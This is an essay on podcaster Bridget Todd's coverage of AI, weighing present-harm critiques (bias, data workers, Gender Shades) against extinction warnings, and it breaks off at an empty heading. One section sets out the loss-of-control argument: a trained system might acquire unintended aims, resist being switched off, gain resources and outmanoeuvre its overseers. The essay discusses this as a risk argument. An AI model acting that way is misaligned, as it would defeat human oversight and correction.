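# Bridget Todd on AI hype, extinction warnings and present harms

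## Bridget Todd, her podcast and the two camps of AI critics

Bridget Todd is an American podcast host, producer and author who covers technology, race and gender. In 2020 she created *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, a podcast about people whom most histories of the internet leave out. Since 2022 she has also hosted *IRL*, a podcast from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, whose later seasons focus on artificial intelligence. People who worry about AI disagree about which dangers matter most, and Todd's comments are part of that argument. Some fear above all that humans will lose control of very capable systems. Others care more about what companies already do with AI: the biased decisions, the poorly paid work behind the products, and the power that a handful of firms gain from them. Todd is much closer to the second group, and she had formed her views before ChatGPT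 came out in late 2022.

### Career and current posts

Todd came to technology through teaching and politics. According to a SiriusXM Media (2020) profile, she started at Howard University, where she taught writing and social change, and then worked with Planned Parenthood, the Women's March and the news channel MSNBC. iHeartRadio's announcement of her new show added that she had trained human rights activists in Australia and run training programmes for Democratic Party operatives. She had already co-hosted *Stuff Mom Never Told You*, an iHeart podcast about feminism. In early 2022 she was also communications director of UltraViolet, a gender-justice advocacy group, according to *Bridget Todd*, her author page at The Nation.

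Todd has worked as an advocate and communicator. She can draw on direct experience when she discusses harassment, disinformation and how platforms treat their users. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for the study of the internet and society, notes that she has worked with Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and TikTok on safety and representation. But she depends on her guests and her reading, as most journalists do, when she discusses how capable an AI model is or whether its makers can control it.

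The center lists her as an affiliate (an older page on her show's site has "fellow") and as a Technology in the Public Interest Fellow at the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation, however, says that the OpEd Project runs the fellowship with MacArthur's support, and that journalists coach the twenty fellows in bringing their views into public debate. Todd's cohort includes Krystal Kauffman of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, two organisations known for work on labour and corporate power in AI. *The Tragedy and Ecstasy of AI Companions (with Bridget Todd)* (Cole, August 2026) lists the same two posts and an audiobook on AI and intimacy that Todd and Michael Amato released in July.

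According to Mozilla's *About IRL*, the podcast began in 2017 and had two earlier hosts, Veronica Belmont and Manoush Zomorodi, before Mozilla relaunched it in 2022 with Todd and a season that doubled as its Internet Health Report. Todd hosts the show, but Mozilla's Insights team leads the editorial direction, Solana Larsen edits, and an outside company, Pacific Content, leads production. Her narration on *IRL* is therefore decent evidence of what she was willing to say, but weaker evidence of what she would have chosen to cover, for which her own show is the better guide.

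### Who owns the show

In the show's first episode, Todd credits it to iHeartRadio and Unbossed Creative, and she reads out the same credit in January 2026. Unbossed Creative is her own company, which she founded and was running as chief executive when the show launched. iHeart is the large American radio and podcast company, and in There Are No Girls on the Internet's *The Big AI Podcast Rejection* (2026) Todd calls it the company that publishes her podcast. The copyright line on the Audible listing, iHeartPodcasts' *There Are No Girls on the Internet*, names iHeartMedia, Inc. for 2026. Some of the show's 2026 notes describe it as an independent media company, which fits only part of this evidence.

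Most likely, Todd's company co-produces the show, and iHeart publishes it and claims the copyright. The credits don't show what the contract allows, and the arrangement may have changed since the spring.

The question matters mostly because of possible conflicts of interest. iHeart depends on advertising, and its promotional video *How iHeart Hosts Turn Authenticity Into Advertising Impact* presents Todd to marketers. The January episode was an interview with iHeart's head of podcasts about the company's decision to keep AI-generated hosts off its network. Todd admitted on air that she was biased, as a human who hosts a podcast. These credits tie the show to a media company with a commercial stake in how audiences feel about AI, but none ties it to an AI developer.

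### The premise

The show's premise is that women, Black people, queer people and other marginalized groups helped to build the internet and its culture, and that the usual story omits them. Todd opens the first episode, *How women built the Internet* (2020), with that story, which she calls "bullshit": men built computers, then the internet, and women have been trying to get into the club ever since. She says early computing was women's office work, so much so that after the Second World War people measured computing power in "kilo-girls", each roughly what a thousand women could calculate.

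Her guest, the tech historian Claire Evans, explains how women lost ground in computing. Women who had learned programming in the war effort later shaped the early computing industry. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, the field became lucrative, the first generation aged out, and younger women found few openings to replace them. Advertisers then sold computers to men, often with a model draped over the machine. Evans blames money more than men. She is also wary of histories that replace great men with great women, since they would still credit a few exceptional people for what many people did together.

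The website of There Are No Girls on the Internet extends the argument to #BlackLivesMatter and #MeToo, movements that women and communities of colour started and sustained. The historical argument is well supported, and Todd uses it as a method for choosing stories. It cannot settle whether any particular AI product harms anyone, and she does not really use it that way.

She explained the method in a listener-questions episode, *Would you rather marry Musk, Zuckerberg, or Bezos* (2026). She starts with a conversation everyone is already having and looks for what people are missing. Usually, she said, the missing part concerns women, Black people, trans people, disabled people, Indigenous people or people who work for a living. In her view, technology reporting focuses on founders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and leaves out the ordinary people who use the products.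 She has claimed that she can apply this method to any technology story.

Looking for an overlooked harm in every story is a good way to find cases, but because the search usually succeeds, it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. An episode built this way can show that a system hurt particular people, but not how the damage compares with any good the system does elsewhere.

The show's episodes are interviews, commentary by Todd alone, or weekly news roundups. *Introducing*, a set of mid-2026 show notes from There Are No Girls on the Internet, promises stories about AI, power, gender, race and "who actually gets hurt when systems fail". Amato and the show's editor, Joey Patt, also speak on air, so an opinion voiced on the programme may not be Todd's.

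### An early example: Sydette Harry

Todd used this method before AI dominated technology news, in her interview with Sydette Harry, a writer and archivist. The episode, *The Future of the Internet with Sydette Harry* (2021), came out on 16 March as part of *DISINFORMED*, a There Are No Girls on the Internet miniseries on disinformation. Harry got into technology by selling the first iPhones at Apple's Fifth Avenue store for less than $20 an hour, and she blogged on the long train ride home to Far Rockaway. Later she led research on user communities at the Coral Project, which made comment software for newspapers.

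Harry's main idea comes from the theatre. She says the internet has a huge cast, but its designers keep a single "point of view character" in mind, a white man between 25 and 60, of a certain class. Everyone else gets that position briefly, perhaps for one viral moment. Her example is Clubhouse, an audio chat app that was fashionable at the time. It did not work on Android phones and had no captions, so a deaf person could hardly use it. The cultural figures who were excited about it would not run into the problem themselves.

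Todd then reads from a *Wired* essay in which Harry argues that harm to Black women does not bring change until it reaches others, and that conspiracy campaigns later adopted tactics people had once used against Black women for laughs. When journalists tell Harry that all this began in 2016, she answers that she had her first run-ins with some of the same people in 2012 and 2014. Speaking two months after the attack on the US Capitol, Todd says that if somebody with power had listened to the Black women who had long talked about online harassment, "this whole thing might've gone differently".

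Harry's dates support the claim that there was an early warning. Heeding it might have prevented the attack, but neither woman offers evidence that it would have. Todd can still apply the reasoning to almost anything: harm reaches the least protected people first, they describe it, the people in charge do not consult them, and the harm spreads. For any technology, she can ask who is harmed and who decides. With a program that ranks job applicants, the questions are which applicants it wrongly rejects and whether any of them had a say before an employer bought it. Cole reports that in August 2026 Todd was asking the question about who decides of people with chatbot partners, when she asked whether they were comfortable with companies owning and controlling something so intimate.

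Harry adds the qualification that she wants to speak only where she has expertise. She declines to answer for sex workers, and says that if people's lives depended on her mathematics, she would tell them to hire someone else. By that standard, engineers also deserve a hearing when they warn about how AI systems work, whoever they are.

### Two kinds of worry about AI

The engineers' most serious warnings are about systems more powerful than anything Todd and Harry discussed. Several leading companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so two people can agree on what every current system can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

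The argument for taking that possibility seriously starts with how modern AI systems are made. Developers train a system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output scores well on some measure, rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so it can score well for reasons they never intended. On this argument, a capable enough system with almost any aim would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gain money, computing power or influence, because those help with nearly any goal. If it could also outmanoeuvre the people overseeing it, they might not get another chance to correct its aims.

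Sceptics mostly dispute whether training produces stable aims of this kind, or whether abilities could run so far ahead of oversight. Believers, for their part, need not be certain. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, which is a reason to act even for someone who thinks disaster unlikely. (The 1% is only an illustration. Published guesses run from almost zero to well over half, and no agreed method exists for choosing among them.)

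Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, gives a further reason to worry about extinction, which would also prevent every later generation from existing. But the basic argument doesn't depend on longtermism, because the 80 million people in the example are alive now. People in both camps care about later generations. Harry spoke at length about what Black people hand down across time. She was angry that people who die earlier than others, and cannot wait, are told "we'll get to it".

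Other critics start from the harm AI systems do to people now. A system that learns from past decisions tends to repeat the prejudice in them. Workers label training data and screen violent material, often for low pay and out of users' sight. Evans had made a similar point about social media moderators in Todd's first episode. Platforms pay them to care, she said, "but we don't care about them". A few companies own the leading models and the computers that run them, so those companies choose what to build. Someone who loses a job or a loan to an error may never learn that a machine was involved.

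AI ethics researchers study such harms along with surveillance and corporate power, and many of them criticize talk about extinction. Their evidence is better in that an investigator can count wrongful rejections or interview a data worker, while nobody can observe an extinction in advance. But we can learn little from past harms about systems with abilities that no earlier system had.

The two worries are compatible, and a company that hides its test results should alarm both groups. But the groups compete for attention, money and legislation, and they differ over whom to trust. AI hype, which is promotion that claims more for an AI product or for AI's future than the evidence supports, bears on that question of trust. Todd knew the pattern from her own working life. In the Harry interview, she recalls Facebook announcing that video was the future, and newsrooms, including hers, following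 its lead by laying off thousands of media workers. She says Facebook turned out to have been inflating its video figures.

For someone with that memory, a company's warning that its product might be powerful enough to end the world can sound like another advertisement, and sometimes it may be one. But a speaker's motive does not make a claim false, and a boast that went beyond the evidence in 2023 may be accurate in 2026. Todd's premise leads her to focus on present harms and gives her good reason to distrust promoters, but it does not settle whether people could lose control of AI.

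### What the record can prove

Most of what Todd has said about AI exists only as audio. By May 2026 the aggregator Play Podcasts counted 412 episodes of her show, There Are No Girls on the Internet, totalling about 310 hours. Official pages are good evidence for posts, credits and dates, but they can contain mistakes, and the summary above Cole's article calls her "Bridget Jones". Show notes prove that an episode covered a subject or linked to an article, but not what Todd said about it. Official transcripts label the speakers, so they can establish who said what, except where the transcriber could not make out the words. Machine-made transcripts need more caution. In the podcast app Metacast's version of the Harry interview, Todd and her guest are both labelled "Speaker 1", Sydette becomes "Sadette" and "The Death", and the assumed user aged 25 to 60 becomes "five to sixty". The official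 transcript has Harry disclaiming expertise in "the mechanics of it", while the Metacast version has "the mechanics of AI", which makes better sense in the sentence. Only the recording can settle which she said. Todd's own recollections also need checking. In January 2026 she thought the show had launched in May 2020, but its website dates the first episode to 7 July.

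## 2022 to 2024: biased systems, hidden workers and the argument over extinction warnings

In 2022 Todd covered AI for the whole sixth season of *IRL*, which Mozilla (2022) presented as stories about people who make AI more trustworthy. One guest, Yeshimabeit Milner, runs Data for Black Lives, a non-profit that opposes AI surveillance of Black and Brown communities. Another, Yves Moreau, wants journals to retract papers that use facial recognition and DNA profiling on minority groups. In Mozilla's *The AI Medicine Cabinet* (2022), which came out eleven weeks before ChatGPT, Todd calls herself a huge fan of science fiction and wonders whether people get "too swept away by the promise" of medical technology.

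### Open models

The seventh season ran from October to December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. In the trailer, Mozilla's *We're Back! IRL Season 7*, Todd says that what is good for trillion-dollar companies isn't necessarily good for people, and asks whether the risks and rewards of AI can be balanced. She opens the first episode, Mozilla's *With AIs Wide Open* (2023), with one of the rewards. She first used ChatGPT to help her write a difficult personal email, and was amazed when it produced something she might have said.

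The episode is about whether companies should let anyone download and modify a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. David Evan Harris researched responsible AI at Meta until the company laid him off in 2022. He had a long history with open-source software, but Meta's Llama models gave him second thoughts about it, mainly because an intelligence agency could use one to run a large influence campaign. He also describes how a bank could use a language model to assess loans without testing it for bias, so that people lose out on mortgages because of their race. Todd says that Harris worries about unknown long-term harm but also about "the harms of the here and now". That mention of long-term harm is the closest the episode comes to discussing extinction.

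Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits training data, wants more openness because she cannot audit data without access to it. When Meta released Llama as an open model, she went straight to the paper's data section and found one small paragraph. Todd says that Birhane and her colleagues had already documented so much racism and sexism in a leading image collection that its owners withdrew it "after decades of use". This was probably 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT built in 2006 and took down in 2020, so "decades" exaggerates how long it was in use.

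These two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Harris fears what people will do with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody can recall them after release. Birhane mostly needs access to the data. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, makes the general point that openness is a matter of degree, because a developer can open the code, data, documentation and weights separately. A company could therefore show auditors its data and keep its weights private. Todd asks builders and regulators to find a balance but doesn't say where it lies.

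Luccioni also studies models' energy use. According to Todd, she said that training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, emitted as much carbon as 500 transatlantic flights. The comparison holds only if a "flight" means one passenger's trip, because Luccioni's published figure is about 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a full airliner can emit more than 100 tonnes per crossing.

### The people behind the data

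The second episode, Mozilla's *The Humans in the Machine*, has the season's best evidence of harm, because the workers describe it themselves. Richard Mathenge led a team in Nairobi for the outsourcing company Sama. The team read and labelled violent sexual text for hours to train ChatGPT not to produce it. Mathenge says he asked for psychiatric help for the team, that Sama did too little, and that marriages broke up afterwards. The episode includes no reply from Sama, which had told *Time* magazine that workers could see licensed therapists.

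Todd says that Sama charged OpenAI six to nine times what it paid junior workers, who earned less than $2 an hour. Her figures match Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation for *Time*, where he reported that OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour and workers took home between $1.32 and $2. But her date looks wrong. She says Sama hired Mathenge "late last year", which would be 2022, while Perrigo reported that OpenAI signed the contracts in late 2021 and Sama ended the work in early 2022.

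Krista Pawloski labels data through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where a client can reject a whole batch of work without giving a reason. Rejections lower a worker's rating, and a worker with too many can no longer get jobs. Pawloski's group took a petition to Amazon and brought along a worker who had lost her income this way. Pawloski says Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but claimed that it could not remove them.

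Safiya Husain's company, Karya, is the episode's evidence that low pay for data work isn't inevitable. It pays workers in India at least 400 rupees (about $5) an hour, around 20 times the local minimum wage, and Husain says it could still make a 30 to 40% profit. Karya also pays workers royalties when it resells their data, but only a couple of hundred of its more than 30,000 workers have received them so far, so the royalties are much weaker evidence than the wage.

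Todd puts "intelligent" in scare quotes and says that hiding the workers serves "a corporate narrative of software with superhuman abilities". Mercy Mutemi, a Kenyan lawyer who has represented nearly 200 data workers, says that there is no magic in these products, only people. They are right that the labour is real and that companies have reasons to hide it. But we can infer little from this about how capable the software is or could become, because a system that learned from thousands of underpaid people might still outperform each of them.

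The problem continued after the season ended. In March 2026, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) released a podcast episode about the workers who label data and moderate content for AI, and its host still called them "often invisible".

### People who build AI

Todd doesn't reject AI. Mozilla's *Season 7* (2023) lists several guests who were building it, including Keoni Mahelona, whose Māori media network makes its own language tools, and Kathleen Siminyu, who works on Kiswahili voice technology. The first episode featured Andriy Mulyar, whose company offers a chatbot that runs on an ordinary computer without an internet connection. Mulyar admits that somebody could cheaply build chatbots to manipulate 10,000 voters, but he is more worried about one or two companies controlling the flow of information.

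In Mozilla's *The Art of AI*, Todd makes a tune for the episode with Loudly, an AI music generator whose chief executive says it never scrapes other people's music. She points out that Loudly also trains on songs people made in one of its other apps, and asks whether users will notice this in the terms and conditions. She also worries about losing control of her own voice, now that Spotify clones podcasters' voices to translate their shows.

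Todd's guest Van Robichaux, a comedy writer, helped the Hollywood writers' union prepare its demands on AI. He thought banning AI would be silly, since Microsoft Word was about to include it, but he feared that studios would use it as a pretext for paying less. The union won a rule that a writer who reworks an AI-generated script must get the full rate for original work. Todd keeps asking about consent, pay and control in this season, and people can bargain over all three.

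### Joy Buolamwini and *Gender Shades*

Todd also interviewed Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, around the time President Biden issued his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The show notes from There Are No Girls on the Internet, titled *Biden’s executive order on AI protects privacy and boosts inclusion*, credit Black women, including Buolamwini, for the order and say that people are finally starting to listen to her. The notes do not show what either woman said in the interview.

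In Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI* (2023), Buolamwini calls the order a step in the right direction. In a public radio interview carried by WFDD, she said she was encouraged to see it adopt principles from the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as protection from algorithmic discrimination and a human fallback when a system fails. Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism* covers a closed-door meeting on AI that she and other experts had with Biden. The credit is therefore reasonable, although many other people also shaped the order.

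Joy Buolamwini's best-known research began when face-analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from 1,270 portraits of legislators in three African and three European countries. They compared error rates by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to the sun. (Skin type is not the same as skin colour, a distinction Buolamwini discusses in SuperDataScience's *Unmasking A.I. Injustice, with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*.) Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after the companies had released new versions.

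| Company | All faces, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

IBM's program was wrong about one face in eight overall. It misjudged one in three darker-skinned women but only about one in 300 lighter-skinned men, a gap the average doesn't show. The retest is good evidence that much of the gap was fixable. Publishing the companies' names probably helped, since Amazon's program, which the first study had left out, still misjudged 31% of darker-skinned women.

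*Gender Shades* tested programs that guess a person's gender, not the kind police use to match a face to an identity. The study still often comes up in discussions of wrongful arrest, which the host of Pioneers of AI lists among the dangers of biased AI in the episode *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face-matching programs and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some racial groups as for others, though the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps.

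The 2017 error rates are too old to describe current products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature. Buolamwini's argument has also moved beyond accuracy. In Design Matters' *Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, she says that "accurate systems can be abused", so people must also ask which technologies they want. An error-free face-matching system, for example, would be more effective for surveillance.

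Policy has gone the other way. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A speaker whose talk Stanford University reported said Trump's later order on "Preventing Woke AI" treated attempts to reduce bias as ideological. A Colorado bill would have made companies test for bias in AI that affects decisions about healthcare, hiring or housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the Department of Justice joined the suit, and the final bill was much weaker.

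### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and within days he was back with a new board. Todd discussed the crisis with the economist Misty Heggeness in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI CEO drama shows the shortcomings of male leadership* (2023), an episode of her podcast There Are No Girls on the Internet. They read it as a story about gender. Both women on the board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats, while one of the men who had voted against Altman kept his. Todd says a Black woman who behaved as Altman did would have received very different coverage. She says she wouldn't trust these men to "drive the first leg of a long car trip", let alone to build everyone's future.

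The two women discuss who has power at OpenAI but say little about the board's purpose. OpenAI's structure let a non-profit board overrule the company's commercial interests, but the crisis suggested that staff and investors could overrule the board. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors and misinformed them about safety procedures. She and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. Todd, who deplored the removal of Toner and McCauley, was therefore defending women from circles that worry about losing control of AI. Like them, she objected to a chief executive whom nobody could hold to account.

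Todd directly compares the two camps once in that episode. People championed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, when he spoke about his fears in 2023, whereas Google had pushed Gebru out after she criticized the risks of AI. The contrast is fair, but race and gender may not explain all of it, because Hinton resigned before he spoke and Gebru was still an employee. It is also no reason to think Hinton is wrong. If companies ignored one group's early warnings, that is a reason to listen to the next group as well.

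### The warnings of 2023

Hinton was one of many people who issued warnings that year. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). On 30 May, Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

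Todd mentions neither document in the OpenAI episode or in the *IRL* episodes on open models, data workers and artists, and her opinion of them at the time is not established. (She discussed the link between extinction stories and sales pitches in 2026.) Other critics responded immediately. The headline of Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the statement possible hype. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a more careful objection, recorded in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Torres argued that elites care about extinction because it would kill them too, while AI harms that fall on marginalized people "don't get signatures like this". Torres added that if money goes to preventing hypothetical disasters, those people will "continue to be ignored".

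The second half of that is the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from present harms. This can be true even if the danger of extinction is real, and it wouldn't be proved by showing that every signatory had selfish motives.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres explained where they think the extinction warnings come from. The acronym covers seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four expect technology to remake human beings or spread them through space. Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning, and much of that community has worried about AI for two decades.

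According to the paper, these movements share members, funders and ideas, and they descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. People from the movements went on to found or fund leading AI companies, so on this account the race for AGI continues an old project of perfecting humanity and excludes the same people. Critics call those who expect abundance from AI "boosters" and those who expect catastrophe "doomers". On the paper's account, the two groups seem to be parts of one movement, since both treat AGI as the most important event in history.

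There is real evidence for the historical part, but an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. The eugenicists Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher developed much of modern statistics, which *Gender Shades* relies on. Whether training can produce systems with aims that nobody intended does not depend on who first worried about it.

The thesis also fits many of the worried people badly, because people can fear extinction without being longtermists. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. The survey didn't ask whether they were longtermists, but it is hard to believe that most of them were. The thesis's label also covers both people who want to stop AGI and people who want to build it faster, so no one can use it to predict what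 a person will do about AGI.

These objections don't refute the paper's engineering argument. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for. Because AGI is meant to do anything, they argue, no one can specify the conditions under which it is safe, so developers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Many people who fear extinction would agree with nearly all of this.

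The thesis is Gebru and Torres's, and there is no good basis for crediting it to Todd. She praised Gebru five months before the paper came out but did not mention the seven movements. The iHeartPodcasts listings of her show for July 2024 to July 2025 and for October and November 2025 include no interview with Gebru, Torres, the linguist Emily Bender or the sociologist Alex Hanna. Earlier episodes could still include one. Bender and Hanna, both prominent critics of AI hype, appeared together on a KQED podcast. The AI ethics researchers who have been Todd's guests include Buolamwini, Birhane, Harris and Luccioni, whom Mozilla brought back for a later season of *IRL*. Mozilla also lists Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, as a guest in the seventh season.

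### Testing the distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some to read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and some to read about AI's benefits. Everyone then rated how much various risks worried them. If the distraction argument held for these readers, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered their concern about present harms.

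Catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left their concern about present harms about as high as before. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes was not a supporter of extinction warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the result, criticizes her for announcing it with a jibe about "sci-fi doom" and infers that any bias she had was against such warnings.

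The experiments are strong evidence about how a few headlines affect people's opinions, but much weaker evidence about politics. Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk at once, while a legislator with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. A single sitting also can't reproduce years of news coverage. Hoes made the modest claim in the University of Zurich announcement that attention to long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

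Extinction warnings may not even have held the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the warnings have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, any distraction must have mostly affected officials and donors, whom nobody has studied in a comparable experiment.

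Government actions in the autumn of 2023 support both sides of the argument. Biden's order required companies to share safety-test results for their most powerful models and directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. Two days later Britain opened an international summit that focused on the dangers of the most advanced systems. More than 100 civil society groups and experts protested that it had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

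## 2025 to early 2026: doubts about AI's abilities and the spread of AI-made video

By 2025 some prominent critics doubted that AI was becoming powerful, which most people arguing about it in 2023 had assumed. Ed Zitron, one of the most vocal, runs a public relations firm and hosts *Better Offline*, another iHeart podcast, where he argues that generative AI costs far more to run than customers will pay for it. In June 2025 he joined Todd for one of her weekly news roundups.

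iHeartPodcasts' notes for the episode, *Elon's Extortion Play; All-In Goes MIA; LA Protests Flooded With Disinfo*, mention "billion-dollar AI fails". They link to a report on senators who wanted Meta to answer for chatbots posing as licensed therapists, and to a *Guardian* column about AI systems that fail at "puzzles a child can do". They don't show whether Todd or Zitron made each argument. The financial case against AI is Zitron's, since he has made it at length elsewhere, but it is not established whether Todd shares it. In January 2026 she called his show one of her favourite iHeart podcasts and affectionately described its listeners as haters.

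### The puzzle study

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, wrote the *Guardian* column about *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple. In it, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested "reasoning models", which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Ordinary mathematics tests are a poor way to study these models, because the answers may be in the training data and researchers can't raise the difficulty gradually. The Apple team therefore used four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator.

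The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. In the other three puzzles, the models had to swap rows of checkers, ferry people across a river under restrictions on who could be left with whom, and rearrange stacks of blocks.

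Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest versions, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well short of their output limit. Most damagingly, the models did hardly any better on the Tower of Hanoi when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt. A child can solve the small versions, as Marcus says, but very few children could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

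Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had scored the models as failing it. He also argued that the models ran out of space, because they had to list every move. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well. (Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.)

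He was right about the river puzzle, but the space limit doesn't explain why the models failed with ten discs. They could write about 64,000 tokens, or word fragments, and a move takes roughly ten, so space becomes an obstacle only at around 13 discs. Accuracy had already collapsed by ten discs, where a solution needs about 10,000 tokens. The study did show that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out a long, exact procedure by hand, even when they knew the procedure. It is much weaker evidence that they could not reason, since a person given the same task would want to write a program.

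Results since then make the broader reading very hard to defend. In July 2025, a month after the Apple paper, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard by solving four problems. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and people first had to translate the problems for it. The 2025 models read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contestants' time limit. Models have improved a lot since then.

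One false step can ruin a proof, so these models were sustaining exact reasoning of a kind that the puzzle results had seemed to rule out. Sceptics can still say that mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof checker can reject bad attempts with little computation and nothing comparable checks a chatbot that offers therapy. The proofs don't refute Zitron's financial argument either, since a company whose models prove theorems can still lose money. But AI's failure at a child's puzzle is no longer a good reason to dismiss warnings about losing control of it.

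### The Sora forecast

OpenAI released its video app Sora on 30 September 2025. Users could generate realistic clips from typed descriptions and scroll through other people's clips in a feed much like TikTok's. Within three days it was the most popular app in Apple's store, according to a podcast summary on StationLM. On 10 October Todd predicted that the app would fail. The March 2026 notes for her show, There Are No Girls on the Internet, refer listeners to that prediction and report that OpenAI was closing the app "barely six months" after its release.

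Her reasons are unclear. The October notes for *Drake Defamation Diss; Trump loses Nobel Prize*, an episode of There Are No Girls on the Internet, link to Zelda Williams's plea that people stop sending her AI videos of her late father, Robin Williams, and to an article about users who turned dead celebrities into puppets, so consent was evidently one of the subjects. But many objectionable products do very well, so an objection to a product isn't a reason to expect it to fail.

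The accounts of why OpenAI closed Sora are mostly about money. Tech Brew suggested that the company had decided a "side quest" was not worth the trouble, even with a possible $1 billion investment from Disney, and was betting on business customers and coding tools as it tried to keep up with Anthropic and Google. On the podcast Zero Takes, Cosmic Skye, one of the app's five most popular creators, blamed bugs, the high cost of computing, and a company that chased new users instead of keeping the ones it had. She also said Sora lost momentum when OpenAI removed characters belonging to other companies.

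Todd deserves some credit for predicting the outcome when the download charts suggested the opposite. How far the closure supports her reasoning depends on why she expected it. If she expected people to lose interest, Skye's complaint about retention fits. If she expected disputes over the use of people's likenesses or characters to hurt the app, the missing characters fit in part. If she expected disgust at racist or ghoulish clips to sink it, that cause appears in neither account. We can also learn little about her skill as a forecaster from one correct prediction unless we know about her misses.

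The closure is poor evidence that AI in general was failing. If Tech Brew is right, OpenAI gave up video because it expected to earn more from other uses of AI. When the app launched, Cal Newport had raised the possibility, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, that the company itself was starting to fail. Investors evidently disagreed, since Tech Brew reported that they had just put $120 billion into OpenAI within about a month.

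The loss of one app also did little to stop the flow of AI video. According to the March notes, one of Sora's main uses was filling the internet with racist and misogynistic "slop". AI slop is low-quality AI-generated text, images, audio or video that people publish in bulk. Todd had been following one particularly ugly kind since before the Sora app existed.

### AI-generated videos of Black women

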